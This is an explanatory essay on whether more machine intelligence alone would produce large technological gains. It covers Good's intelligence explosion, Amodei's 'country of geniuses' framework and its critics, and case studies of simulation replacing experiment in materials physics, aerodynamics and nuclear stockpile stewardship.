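# Whether More Intelligence Alone Yields Large Technological Gains

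## What does it mean for intelligence alone to produce technology?

To improve technology, people think up designs, do calculations, run experiments, build prototypes, learn from what breaks, and persuade others to pay for the result and permit it. Cognitive labour is the thinking part of this work, whether people or machines do it. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which adds some urgency to the old question of how much new technology would follow if cognitive labour became abundant and very good while everything else stayed the same.

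The debate is about disembodied intelligence, meaning a thinking system that runs on computers and acts on the physical world only through people, instruments or machines it can direct. Some people hold that a shortage of thought has always limited technological progress, so a large supply of it would bring new medicines, materials and machines in quick succession. They argue in part that a good enough reasoner might find efficient ways to simulate things that engineers now have to build and test. Others hold that experiments, practical experience and institutions limit the rate of progress, and that extra intelligence soon adds little.

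### The last invention

The classic statement of the optimistic case is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations of the sentence sometimes omit that proviso, but Vernor Vinge's essay on the Singularity includes it. In a 1959 report quoted by Stafforini, Good had written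 even more plainly that people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and would no longer need to work.

The argument has a gap because Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, while the conclusion covers invention in general. This hardly matters for software, since a finished design for a program is very nearly the program. But a design for a better chip still needs a factory, and it may fail there for reasons nobody foresaw.

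The writer Magnus Vinding traces this sort of gap to two meanings of the word "intelligence". It can mean individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive ability is clearly part of the ability to achieve goals, but people disagree about how large a part. Building a skyscraper or sending a spacecraft to the moon takes cranes, alloys, fuel and thousands of trained workers as well as clever people. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a similar division by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who break "intelligence" into capability and power and argue that using one word for both has confused thinking about advanced AI.

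Vinding places the two meanings at opposite ends of a spectrum. At one end, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck in technology, the step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. Machines that outthink people would remove this main limit, and the economy might then double in months or weeks. At the other end, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many, alongside energy, manufacturing equipment and specialised tools, and growth continues roughly along its present trend even after machines outthink people. Vinding finds the second view more plausible. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler fit neither end, because they expect explosive growth but think it will come from a whole economy of AI systems and industries developing together.

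The philosopher Nick Bostrom has taken a position near the first end. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation, because every invention and theory has passed through a human intellect. But this shows only that minds are necessary for invention, as are materials and tools. Whether more intelligence would have brought the same inventions sooner is a separate historical question.

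### Faster, more numerous or better

Even in the narrow, cognitive sense, intelligence can increase in more than one way. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to baking, where someone can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

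A faster thinker does what a human mind does, but in less time. The guide puts electronic components at about ten million times the speed of neurons, which leaves a lot of room for faster thinking. Having more thinkers helps most when a task splits into parts that can be done at the same time, and it adds communication overhead. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. A better thinker can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice at any speed, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually produce the others, because a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one.

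Faster thinking, more thinkers and better thinking have different effects when research depends on experiments. Suppose a biologist has to wait a week for cells to grow. Thinking faster does not shorten the week. More thinkers can plan and examine many cultures at once, if the laboratory has room, but they must still wait for one result before designing an experiment that depends on it. A better reasoner might need fewer experiments, learning from three well-chosen cultures what would otherwise take thirty.

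People disagree about how much better thinking can get. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in a 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to gain once the ball is very round. He thinks clever people are not quite at the bound, but that their tools already give them much of what machines add, such as speed and perfect memory. Noahpinion replies that large gains could come even if machines never become much smarter than people. Companies can build more data centres and run more copies, and a computer can hold in working memory patterns too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. Both positions are still conjecture.

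More thinkers do not guarantee proportionally more results. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, saying that the community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. A physicist answered that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than the material and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment needed several layers stacked and wired without a flaw. These are forum remarks, and the data are unpublished. Copies of one AI system might share findings more easily than human scientists do, but they would face the same hard experiments.

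### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that intelligence alone produces technology comes in several strengths, and people often offer evidence for a weaker one as though it supported a stronger one. Three are worth keeping apart:

- The weak version: thinking alone transforms fields that consist almost wholly of thinking, such as mathematics and much of software.
- The middle version: AI that can also order experiments greatly speeds up physical technology, such as drugs, batteries and machines.
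- The strong version: AI could reach advanced physical technology with almost no experiments.

The evidence for the weak version is already good. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when a polynomial mapping has a polynomial inverse, and that AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography at about the same time. The same post adds that daily life has changed little. People still commute, productivity growth is decent but unremarkable, and employment has seen no large disruption. This is evidence against the view that mastery of mathematics would bring everything else with it at once, but it weighs less against the middle version, which allows time for laboratories and factories to respond.

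The weak version could still matter a great deal to physical technology through better calculation. Engineers already replace tests with simulations where practical. If better mathematics and software made a prohibitively expensive simulation routine, that would be a qualitative change rather than just a speedup.

The best-known expression of the strong version is a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which people extract a surprising amount of structure from a signal that arrives at one bit per second. In its most quoted passage, Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Such a reasoner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them correctly as evidence comes in. The blogger titotal set out to test this claim about the apple. The technology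 writer Kevin Kelly disparagingly uses the name "thinkism" for the belief that thought can replace experiment in this way.

Even if the passage is correct, it is not enough to establish the strong version. Yudkowsky allows that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis at that stage. An intelligence that lists a theory as a candidate does not yet know that the theory is true, and even knowing a law of physics would not give it a working device that uses that law.

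### Amodei's framework

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out a detailed form of the middle version in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

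Amodei rejects two extreme predictions about what such a country would do. The first is that it would solve every scientific and engineering problem almost immediately, transforming the world within seconds or days. Amodei answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, no matter who plans them. The second is that real-world data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei treats this as a serious worry and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising it, but finds it just as implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make rapid progress. This argument relies on intuition, so someone with the opposite intuition has no reason yet to give it up.

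Amodei replaces the two extremes with a more useful question, which is what the marginal returns to intelligence are. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from a little more of that input when the others stay fixed. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. For intelligence, the question is how much faster or further a project goes when the intelligence applied to it rises and everything else stays the same. The answer will vary from task to task, and economists use models of bottlenecks to try to work out what it implies for a whole economy.

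Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do or that must accompany it:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another, each building on the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can cut.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Being cleverer would help them little, except perhaps in building a bigger accelerator sooner.
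- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a vast increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow the spread of things that work. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy.

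Much of Amodei's argument depends on some limits being firmer than others. Physical laws are absolute, but a shortage of data lasts only until someone collects more. Amodei argues that the other factors heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that over time intelligence increasingly provides ways around them, though the limits may never disappear. For example, it might lead to methods that use cells in a dish to study what used to require live animals, instruments that gather the missing data, or a better system of clinical trials.

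Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and new laboratory facilities would have to go right the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are compatible if the main obstacle is getting started, even though 1,000 years of progress in 10 years also averages 100 per year. In the first year, even a brilliant research programme has to use existing instruments and methods, but by the fifth it may have replaced them.

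The case for a tenfold gain rests on the history of biological tools. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, typically a technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries tend to come from a small number of researchers, often the same ones repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and poorly funded. This evidence is suggestive, but long delays may also have occurred because supporting tools such as cheap DNA sequencing arrived late, and researchers who succeed repeatedly may owe something to well-equipped laboratories.

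### Is the framework too cautious?

Many critics of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* thought it underrated AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter pointed out that Amodei imagines AI staying slightly above the best humans, though much faster, for 5 to 10 years, and gives no reason why it should stop there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86* (2024), likewise said it would be very surprising if AI stayed in that range for five years or more while the economy stayed normal. He also reports that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reads the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do if the worst risks were avoided.

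Amodei anticipated this point in a footnote, writing that AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. This reply assumes that those factors are hard to get around, which is the point in dispute. If they are as firm as Amodei thinks, AI far beyond human level would add little to what AI slightly beyond it can do, but if a much better mind could get around them much sooner, the footnote underestimates the effect. One LessWrong commenter asked how anybody could be confident that the bottlenecks have no way around them when the world would be applying many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another argued that Amodei's own account of biology, in which a few general tools overcome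 complexity, should apply to other fields too. This commenter said that molecular manufacturing, if physics permits it, would speed up experiments of every kind, and that humanlike robots might do so at least tenfold.

Neither commenter showed how to get around a particular limit. Citing an enormous amount of thinking does not show how many experiments it would save. Still, an Anthropic employee in the same discussion put the odds at around 30 to 40 percent that technologies such as nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes would arrive within the essay's timeframe of 5 to 10 years, given powerful AI built in roughly the current way.

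Criticism also came from the other side. Zvi reports that Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he considers human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints more binding. *The Engineer as Magus*, an essay on Amodei's vision, compares Amodei with Renaissance magicians and argues that both confuse artifice with intelligence. Amodei's list of factors is compatible with all these critics' views because it names the limits without measuring them. The critics disagree about how firmly each limit holds, and for how long.

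A critic in the LessWrong thread complained that Amodei never asks what would happen if AI enormously expanded energy production and made computers more than a million times as efficient. The critic argued that scale alone would then make a huge number of new calculations feasible.

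## How could more thinking make an unaffordable simulation affordable?

A better method can reduce the computing a simulation needs, sometimes by a factor of thousands or even millions, without new hardware. Bigger data centres make larger calculations feasible, but they don't reduce the computing each one needs. Better methods are the strongest case for intelligence alone producing a qualitative change.

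In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that human thought has already made simulation much faster once. Natural selection tests a change in an animal in the world itself, by letting the animal live or die, so each trial takes about a lifetime. People can simulate "what if" cases in their heads, as when a hunter rejects a bad trap without building it. Vinge estimated that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. If machines ran such simulations much faster still, Vinge expected a break with the human past as large as the one between people and other animals.

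The hunter's shortcut depends on more than speed, though. Imagining a trap is quick because the hunter leaves out almost everything about it, such as the motion of each fibre in the rope, and knows from experience that those details rarely matter. So the earlier jump came from simple models that were accurate enough, and that people had learned from real ropes and animals. Vinge also doubted that speed would be enough, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at high speed, would produce any human insight.

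### Ways to cut the cost

The most direct way to reduce the computation a simulation needs is to find an algorithm that reaches the same answer in fewer steps. The most important factor is how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, N. A computer 10,000 times faster can handle a problem only ten times larger if the steps grow as N⁴, but 10,000 times larger if they grow in proportion to N. For big problems, an algorithm whose steps grow more slowly can therefore help more than decades of better hardware.

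People can also simplify a simulation by leaving something out. Physicists who study semiconductors often ignore the inner electrons of each atom, because these hardly change when atoms join into a crystal. People have to justify an approximation like this, either with theory or by comparing it with something more exact.

Researchers can also save money by training a surrogate model, usually a neural network, on many runs of a costly simulation or on many measurements, so that it can predict new results cheaply. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and recent AI weather models are well-known examples. If the original calculation costs c, each use of the surrogate costs s, and preparing the surrogate costs D, it pays for itself after D/(c − s) uses. A surrogate is therefore well worth building when thousands of people ask the same kind of question every day, but not for one hard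 question.

Finally, researchers can make better choices about what to simulate. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate materials, a rough test that takes one minute and a careful test that takes 100 minutes. Running the careful test on every candidate would take a million minutes. If the laboratory can safely discard 90 percent of the candidates after the rough test, the whole job takes 110,000 minutes, about a ninth as long, even though neither test has become faster.

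These savings multiply if they are independent, so a tenfold gain from each of the four would make a project 10,000 times cheaper. An AI that could work on all four at once would have a lot of room to reduce costs in any field where people have tried only one or two.

### From testing designs to searching for them

A large enough speedup changes how people design things. Suppose a chemist has one computer for a year and wants a material with a property that one candidate in 100,000 has. If each simulation takes 100 minutes, the chemist can test about 5,300 candidates and will probably find nothing, so it makes sense to test only a few that experience suggests. If each simulation takes a second, the chemist can test more than 31 million and should find about 300 that work, without needing a hunch about where to look.

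The threshold is roughly where the number of simulations researchers can run equals 1/p, where p is the share of candidates that work. A tenfold saving in computation makes success likely near this threshold, but well below it the search would still very probably fail. The marginal returns to intelligence in some field could therefore look poor for years and then jump, even if the new ideas were no cleverer than earlier ones.

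The weak point of this argument is accuracy. Suppose the one-second simulation wrongly approves 1 percent of the materials that do not work. The chemist then has about 300 good candidates hidden among 316,000 bad ones. Checking them all with the 100-minute simulation would take 60 years on the same computer, and checking them in a laboratory would probably take longer. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that computational screening already often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction of them fail. A fast simulation therefore brings the qualitative change only if it is also accurate enough, and larger searches require greater accuracy.

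### A worked example: the band gap

titotal, who works in computational physics, has used the band gap of a crystal to show how hard it is to get accuracy at an affordable price. The band gap is a range of energies that no electron in the material can have. Its width, which physicists measure in electronvolts (eV), determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. The task is to predict the gap of an unfamiliar material from its chemical makeup and crystal structure.

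In principle this takes one equation, the Schrödinger equation, known for a century. Its solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because every electron repels every other, nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. On a grid with 10 points along each dimension, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million possible arrangements, and N electrons have 10³ᴺ. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Their wavefunction on this very coarse grid consists of 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

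One exact shortcut uses the fact that electrons are identical. Swapping two of them changes only the sign of the wavefunction, so a computer does not need to store every reordering separately. This divides the total by about 3 × 10²⁹ but still leaves more than 10⁵⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the Earth, so the shortcut alone does not make the simulation feasible.

Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular approach, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, which is far simpler. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons affect one another. Nobody does, so physicists approximate that term. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they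 belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It is fast but often gives a band gap half the true size or less.

A more accurate method, GW, starts from a DFT result and corrects it. G describes how an added or missing electron moves through the material, and W describes the repulsion between two electrons after the others have shifted and weakened it. Computing time typically grows as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of outer electrons. titotal supposed that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and that the two methods' computing times differ only because of these growth laws. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical method that matches GW in accuracy and in computing time at 100 electrons, but whose computing time then grows only in proportion to N.

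| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) | GW accuracy at cost N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years | 1 week |

At 10,000 electrons, the hypothetical method needs a millionth of the computation GW does. A computer a thousand times faster would cut GW's 19,000 years only to 19, still too long for anyone designing a product. With its better growth law, the hypothetical method would take a week on the original computer. If a superhuman physicist could find methods like this for many problems, engineers could run calculations that no realistic budget now covers.

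titotal's reply is that nothing guarantees such a method exists. For any given amount of computing there is some best accuracy that a method can reach, and this is a fact of mathematics. A cleverer mind might get closer to the limit but could not move it. titotal added that the band gap is far from the hardest property to predict, so success there would not imply success with, say, the energy it takes to create a defect in a crystal.

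This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that a superintelligence would find a way. But it doesn't justify certainty that one wouldn't, because nobody knows where the limit lies for band gaps. A former experimental physicist who read the example doubted that human theorists were anywhere near that limit, and asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work on the problem.

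### Near-linear GW

Physicists had already found such a method when titotal wrote in 2023. *Breaking the theoretical scaling limit for predicting quasi-particle energies* (Neuhauser, Gao and colleagues, 2014) describes a form of GW whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of electrons. Conventional GW sums over the states that electrons occupy and a great many empty ones, which may number in the tens of thousands. The new form, stochastic GW, instead uses a small set of random mixtures of these states. Each sample gives a noisy estimate, and the average approaches the GW answer as samples are added. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people can estimate the views of a country, and a larger country does not need a larger poll.

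The saving disappears if larger materials need more samples. Farid (2014) argued that they do in *Comment on "Breaking the theoretical scaling limit for predicting quasi-particle energies"*. In a related calculation of the electrons' kinetic energy, Farid found that the number of random vectors had to grow faster than N², which would make the random approach slower than ordinary methods. A similar weakness did turn up elsewhere in stochastic GW. *Swift GW beyond 10,000 electrons using fractured stochastic orbitals* (2018) reported that one step needed more random functions as the system grew, so computation no longer grew linearly for large systems. Splitting these functions into short fragments fixed the problem without loss of accuracy.

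The method now works on systems much larger than the example. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports calculations of energy levels in silicon clusters of up to 10,001 atoms and 35,144 electrons. Each level took about 45 minutes on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), with a statistical error below 0.03 eV. Every calculation used 1,024 samples, and the error was about as small for the largest cluster as for one with 1,344 electrons. At least for silicon clusters, then, larger systems did not need more samples to keep the error small.

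It is harder to say how much the better algorithm reduced the computation. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier stochastic calculation, on silicon with nearly 11,000 electrons, that took less than 2,000 processor-core hours. Spread over titotal's 128 cores, that would take under 16 hours, less than the week in the table. But the 19,000 years for conventional GW was only an illustration, and real conventional calculations have been far faster. One that they cite handled 10,368 electrons in under ten hours on 10,368 GPUs, or about 100,000 GPU-hours. A GPU does much more work in an hour than a processor core, so the comparison suggests that the stochastic method reduced the computation by a factor of a thousand or more, although the two calculations covered different materials and may have covered different numbers of energy levels. Thinking greatly reduced the computation needed, but people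 with enough hardware could already do the calculation.

A faster GW step also doesn't make the whole simulation fast. The stochastic method starts from a DFT calculation of the same material. On the times in the table, GW for 10,000 electrons would take a week, but the LDA (DFT) calculation before it would take two years. Unless someone speeds up that step too, it becomes the bottleneck, even though it used to be the fast part.

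### How accurate is GW?

A small statistical error means only that the calculation is close to the GW answer, which is itself an approximation. In the work of Thomas and colleagues, the calculated gaps of the largest silicon clusters settled near 1.36 eV, whereas the measured gap of bulk silicon is about 1.1 eV at room temperature. More samples would not remove a difference of this size, though some of it may come from comparing a cluster with a bulk crystal.

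titotal's standard was a gap within 1 percent of the true value for any material. In the 2006 results that titotal used, the best form of GW missed by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. Newer results on more materials are not much closer. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared several forms of GW with experiment. On the 94 materials for which they had results from every method, the best form had an average error of about 0.3 eV. The cheapest had an error of 0.46 eV, not much better than the 0.58 eV of the best DFT functional. The study used several million processor-hours, even though it limited the more demanding forms of GW to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit.

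Some of the error comes from physics that the equations leave out. Atomic vibrations lower the gap of diamond by about 0.4 eV, but the best form of GW in the study ignores them. It still gives 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, because it also underestimates the gap for an unrelated reason and the two errors nearly cancel. More computing would not fix either error. Cognitive labour is needed to work out how to include the vibrations and remove the other error at the same time, and the improved method will probably need more computing to run.

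The calculations have nevertheless become good enough to correct some experiments. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 4.07 eV, while the measurement in their data set was 4.8 eV. They found two older measurements, of 4.10 and 4.04 eV, and signs that carbon dioxide had contaminated the surface in the newer experiment. A thinking system with no laboratory could have found this error from the published record. But the error also shows that the reference values are unreliable. Nobody can confirm a prediction to within 1 percent using a measurement that is off by 15 or 20 percent, so meeting Titotal's standard requires better experiments as well as better theory.

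### Learning the missing term

AI has also begun to improve the approximations themselves. In 2023, titotal thought machine learning might make a large contribution but did not count on it. Most uses at the time sped up DFT or imitated its results, so they could not be more accurate than DFT, but titotal mentioned attempts to find a better exchange-correlation functional as a possible exception.

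Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, have since trained a neural network called Skala to supply that term. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from their own calculations. The data came from wavefunction methods, which stay much closer to the exact equation than DFT does but quickly require too much computation as molecules grow. The network learns how the density in one place affects the energy in another, which older functionals capture only with extra ingredients that take a lot of computation.

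On a standard collection of chemistry problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best of the established "hybrid" functionals in the comparison, which use those extra ingredients, has an error of 3.2, and the popular hybrid B3LYP has 6.4. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 to predict reactions reliably. Skala reaches that level on one important test, the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms, when molecules with unusually complicated electron behaviour are excluded. On a GPU, its exchange-correlation step takes at most 30 percent longer than that of a good non-hybrid functional. Hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. Skala's computing time formally grows as N³ and that of hybrids as N⁴, so the advantage should widen for larger molecules.

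Skala was trained only on molecules and single atoms, so crystals are a harder test. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, used it to calculate the band gaps of 15 solids. The average error was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA and 0.44 eV for HSE, a hybrid that physicists often use for semiconductors. The amount of computation Skala needs still formally grows as N³. The 0.43 eV figure comes from calculations that treated the inner electrons explicitly in most of the solids. Leaving them out in all 15 takes less computation, but it raised the error to 0.78 eV. In a separate test on ten solids, Skala slightly underestimated the size of every crystal, which suggests that it overestimates the attraction between atoms in solids.

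Skala is therefore some way from the hypothetical method in the table. It greatly reduces the error of fast calculations without changing how their computing time scales, and a threefold to sixfold reduction in computing time compared with hybrids would not by itself make an impossible search routine. But it does show that the old trade-off between accuracy and computing time was partly a limit of human design. Theorists have built functionals by hand for some 60 years, and within a few years a trained network did better than the best established ones on this chemistry benchmark.

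The project also offers some evidence that both thinking and computing contributed to the gain. When Luise and colleagues trained a simpler network on the same data, without the part that connects distant places, the error was about twice as large, so that part of the gain came from a better idea. But accuracy also improved as they added more kinds of training data, which they could get only by running calculations that took a lot of computing power. An AI with excellent ideas but little computing power would have got only some of the benefit.

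### Leaving out the electrons

Surrogates that leave out the electrons save much more computing time. A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the positions and types of atoms and predicts the total energy and the force on each atom, which chemists would otherwise get from DFT. It cannot predict a band gap, since it contains no electrons, but forces are enough to simulate how a liquid flows, how a crystal deforms or how a molecule settles on a catalyst. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such models from Meta that cover nearly all the elements. Their computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, and a calculation that takes hours with DFT takes less than a second.

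In this case, the saving makes an impractical simulation practical. A computer simulates moving atoms in steps of about a femtosecond, so a nanosecond takes about a million steps. If DFT needed an hour per step, the simulation would take 114 years. A small UMA model from March 2026 runs 24 steps a second for 1,000 atoms on one GPU, so it would finish in under 12 hours. A researcher can then repeat the simulation for different temperatures or ingredients.

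The accuracy of these models varies widely by subject. Wood and colleagues list rough error targets for practical use, in thousandths of an electronvolt. For inorganic crystals, the small model's error is 17 per atom, within the target range of 10 to 20. For molecules attaching to catalysts, its error is 48, well below the target of 100. But for gases entering metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide, its error is about 300, and the target is again 100. Someone who used the model to search millions of frameworks would get many false alarms.

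A model's time per step can also be a poor guide to its practical efficiency. *UniFFBench* (2025), which tests such models against experimental measurements, found that time per step differed only fourfold between models, but practical efficiency differed more than 53-fold after accounting for simulations that failed to finish. According to *ILMlip* (2026), developers have mostly competed on accuracy, and models built for speed are recent and get their speed from design rather than hardware. If so, better thinking could probably still reduce the computation these simulations need considerably.

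Producing the training data, however, took a great deal of computing. UMA learned from about 500 million atomic structures with DFT results. One of its sources, the dataset introduced in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025), contains more than 140 million DFT calculations and took billions of processor-core hours. By the break-even rule, UMA had to replace around 500 million DFT calculations before it saved any computing, assuming that those calculations take about as much computing as the ones it learned from. Only 500 simulations of a million steps each would require that many. Because Meta has released the model, simulations run by researchers everywhere can count toward that total.

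UMA also inherits the errors of the DFT calculations it learned from. Luise and colleagues propose using data from wavefunction methods to train a better functional, which would then produce better data for training fast potentials. Every step is a calculation, so a disembodied intelligence with enough computers could carry it out without new experiments. It would struggle with materials whose electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that no simple picture of independent electrons comes close to describing them. For these materials, Luise and colleagues say, even producing accurate reference data in quantity will take new scientific and computational advances.

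## Where has computation already replaced physical testing?

For decades, scientists and engineers have been moving work from laboratories and test sites to computers. In some fields they can now calculate what they once could learn only by experiment. But they first had to make a great many measurements, and they usually still test the finished product.

### Wind tunnels

Aircraft designers used to choose the shape of a wing largely by testing scale models in wind tunnels. They now do much of this work with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the air around an aircraft into millions of small cells and calculates the flow from each cell to its neighbours. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) reports that Boeing tested 77 wings in tunnels for the 767, around 1980, but only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later. Boeing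 (2003) had expected such a drop, because only designs that looked promising on the computer would reach the tunnel.

However, total use of wind tunnels did not fall. In *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (2010), Kraft reported that average tunnel hours per new aircraft had kept growing for 30 years, even though tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. Designers were testing fewer shapes, but the computerised controls of modern military aircraft require more measurements of each shape. Civil aircraft also still needed a lot of tunnel time. Boeing's 747-8 had used more than 3,000 hours when Twatchman reported on it, with further tests to come.

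Computational fluid dynamics depends on physical test data. Tinoco describes checking the programs as a never-ending process that is hard without a large experimental database. Engineers also need experience to know which comparisons are meaningful. Boeing's developers once spent nearly a year trying to match a wind-tunnel measurement of a shock wave on a wing, in conditions where tiny changes in speed or angle moved the shock a long way.

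CFD can also predict results before a test. In 2006, several teams calculated how a new fairing, a smooth cover where the wing meets the body, would change the drag of a model aircraft. Their programs gave different answers, although engineers considered the programs validated. The differences shrank after Tinoco left out calculations that predicted a suspiciously large region of detached air. NASA's wind tunnel measurements in October 2007 confirmed the remaining predictions.

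Airflow is hardest to calculate near the limits of flight, where air starts to break away from the wing. NASA has been trying to predict an airliner's maximum lift to within 5 percent, as accurately as a certification flight test can measure it. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial progress, but nobody had yet made such a prediction for an aircraft shape that researchers had not already used to check their methods. Manufacturers still encounter unexpected aerodynamic behavior in flight tests.

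Aviation regulators still rely mainly on physical tests, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include engineers from Boeing and Airbus. One exception is the large antenna cover that airlines add to aircraft already in service. Manufacturers have won approval for these covers by calculation since the early 2000s. The modified aircraft differs only slightly from a design that has already flown.

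The main benefit of computational fluid dynamics (CFD) was better aircraft. Tinoco says Boeing turned to it out of "desperation" when trial and error in the wind tunnel could no longer meet its targets for drag. Kraft estimated that eliminating wind tunnels would save only a fraction of 1 percent of the cost of developing an aircraft. Using tunnels and computers together to finish months or years sooner could save billions of dollars.

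### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and its weapons laboratories have since had to judge whether ageing weapons would still work without setting one off. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how the government replaced the explosions with simulations and smaller experiments. Reis led the planning. In 1993 the planners thought they needed computers 10,000 times as fast as the best available within ten years, because the last experts with test experience would soon retire. The programme met that goal, and by 2016 its computers were about 200 times faster still.

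This let the country keep its weapons without testing them, but it did not save money. The planners expected to spend $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as the test programme had cost, and their plan included a major new facility at each of the three laboratories.

The simulations rely on measurements from the old explosions. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), programs calibrated this way cannot make reliable predictions outside the range of those measurements, and a change in a weapon's design, manufacture or even age might invalidate them. The laboratories therefore keep experimenting. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes experiments that generate new data to check the programs. In May 2026 the head of the agency responsible told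 the Senate that it conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

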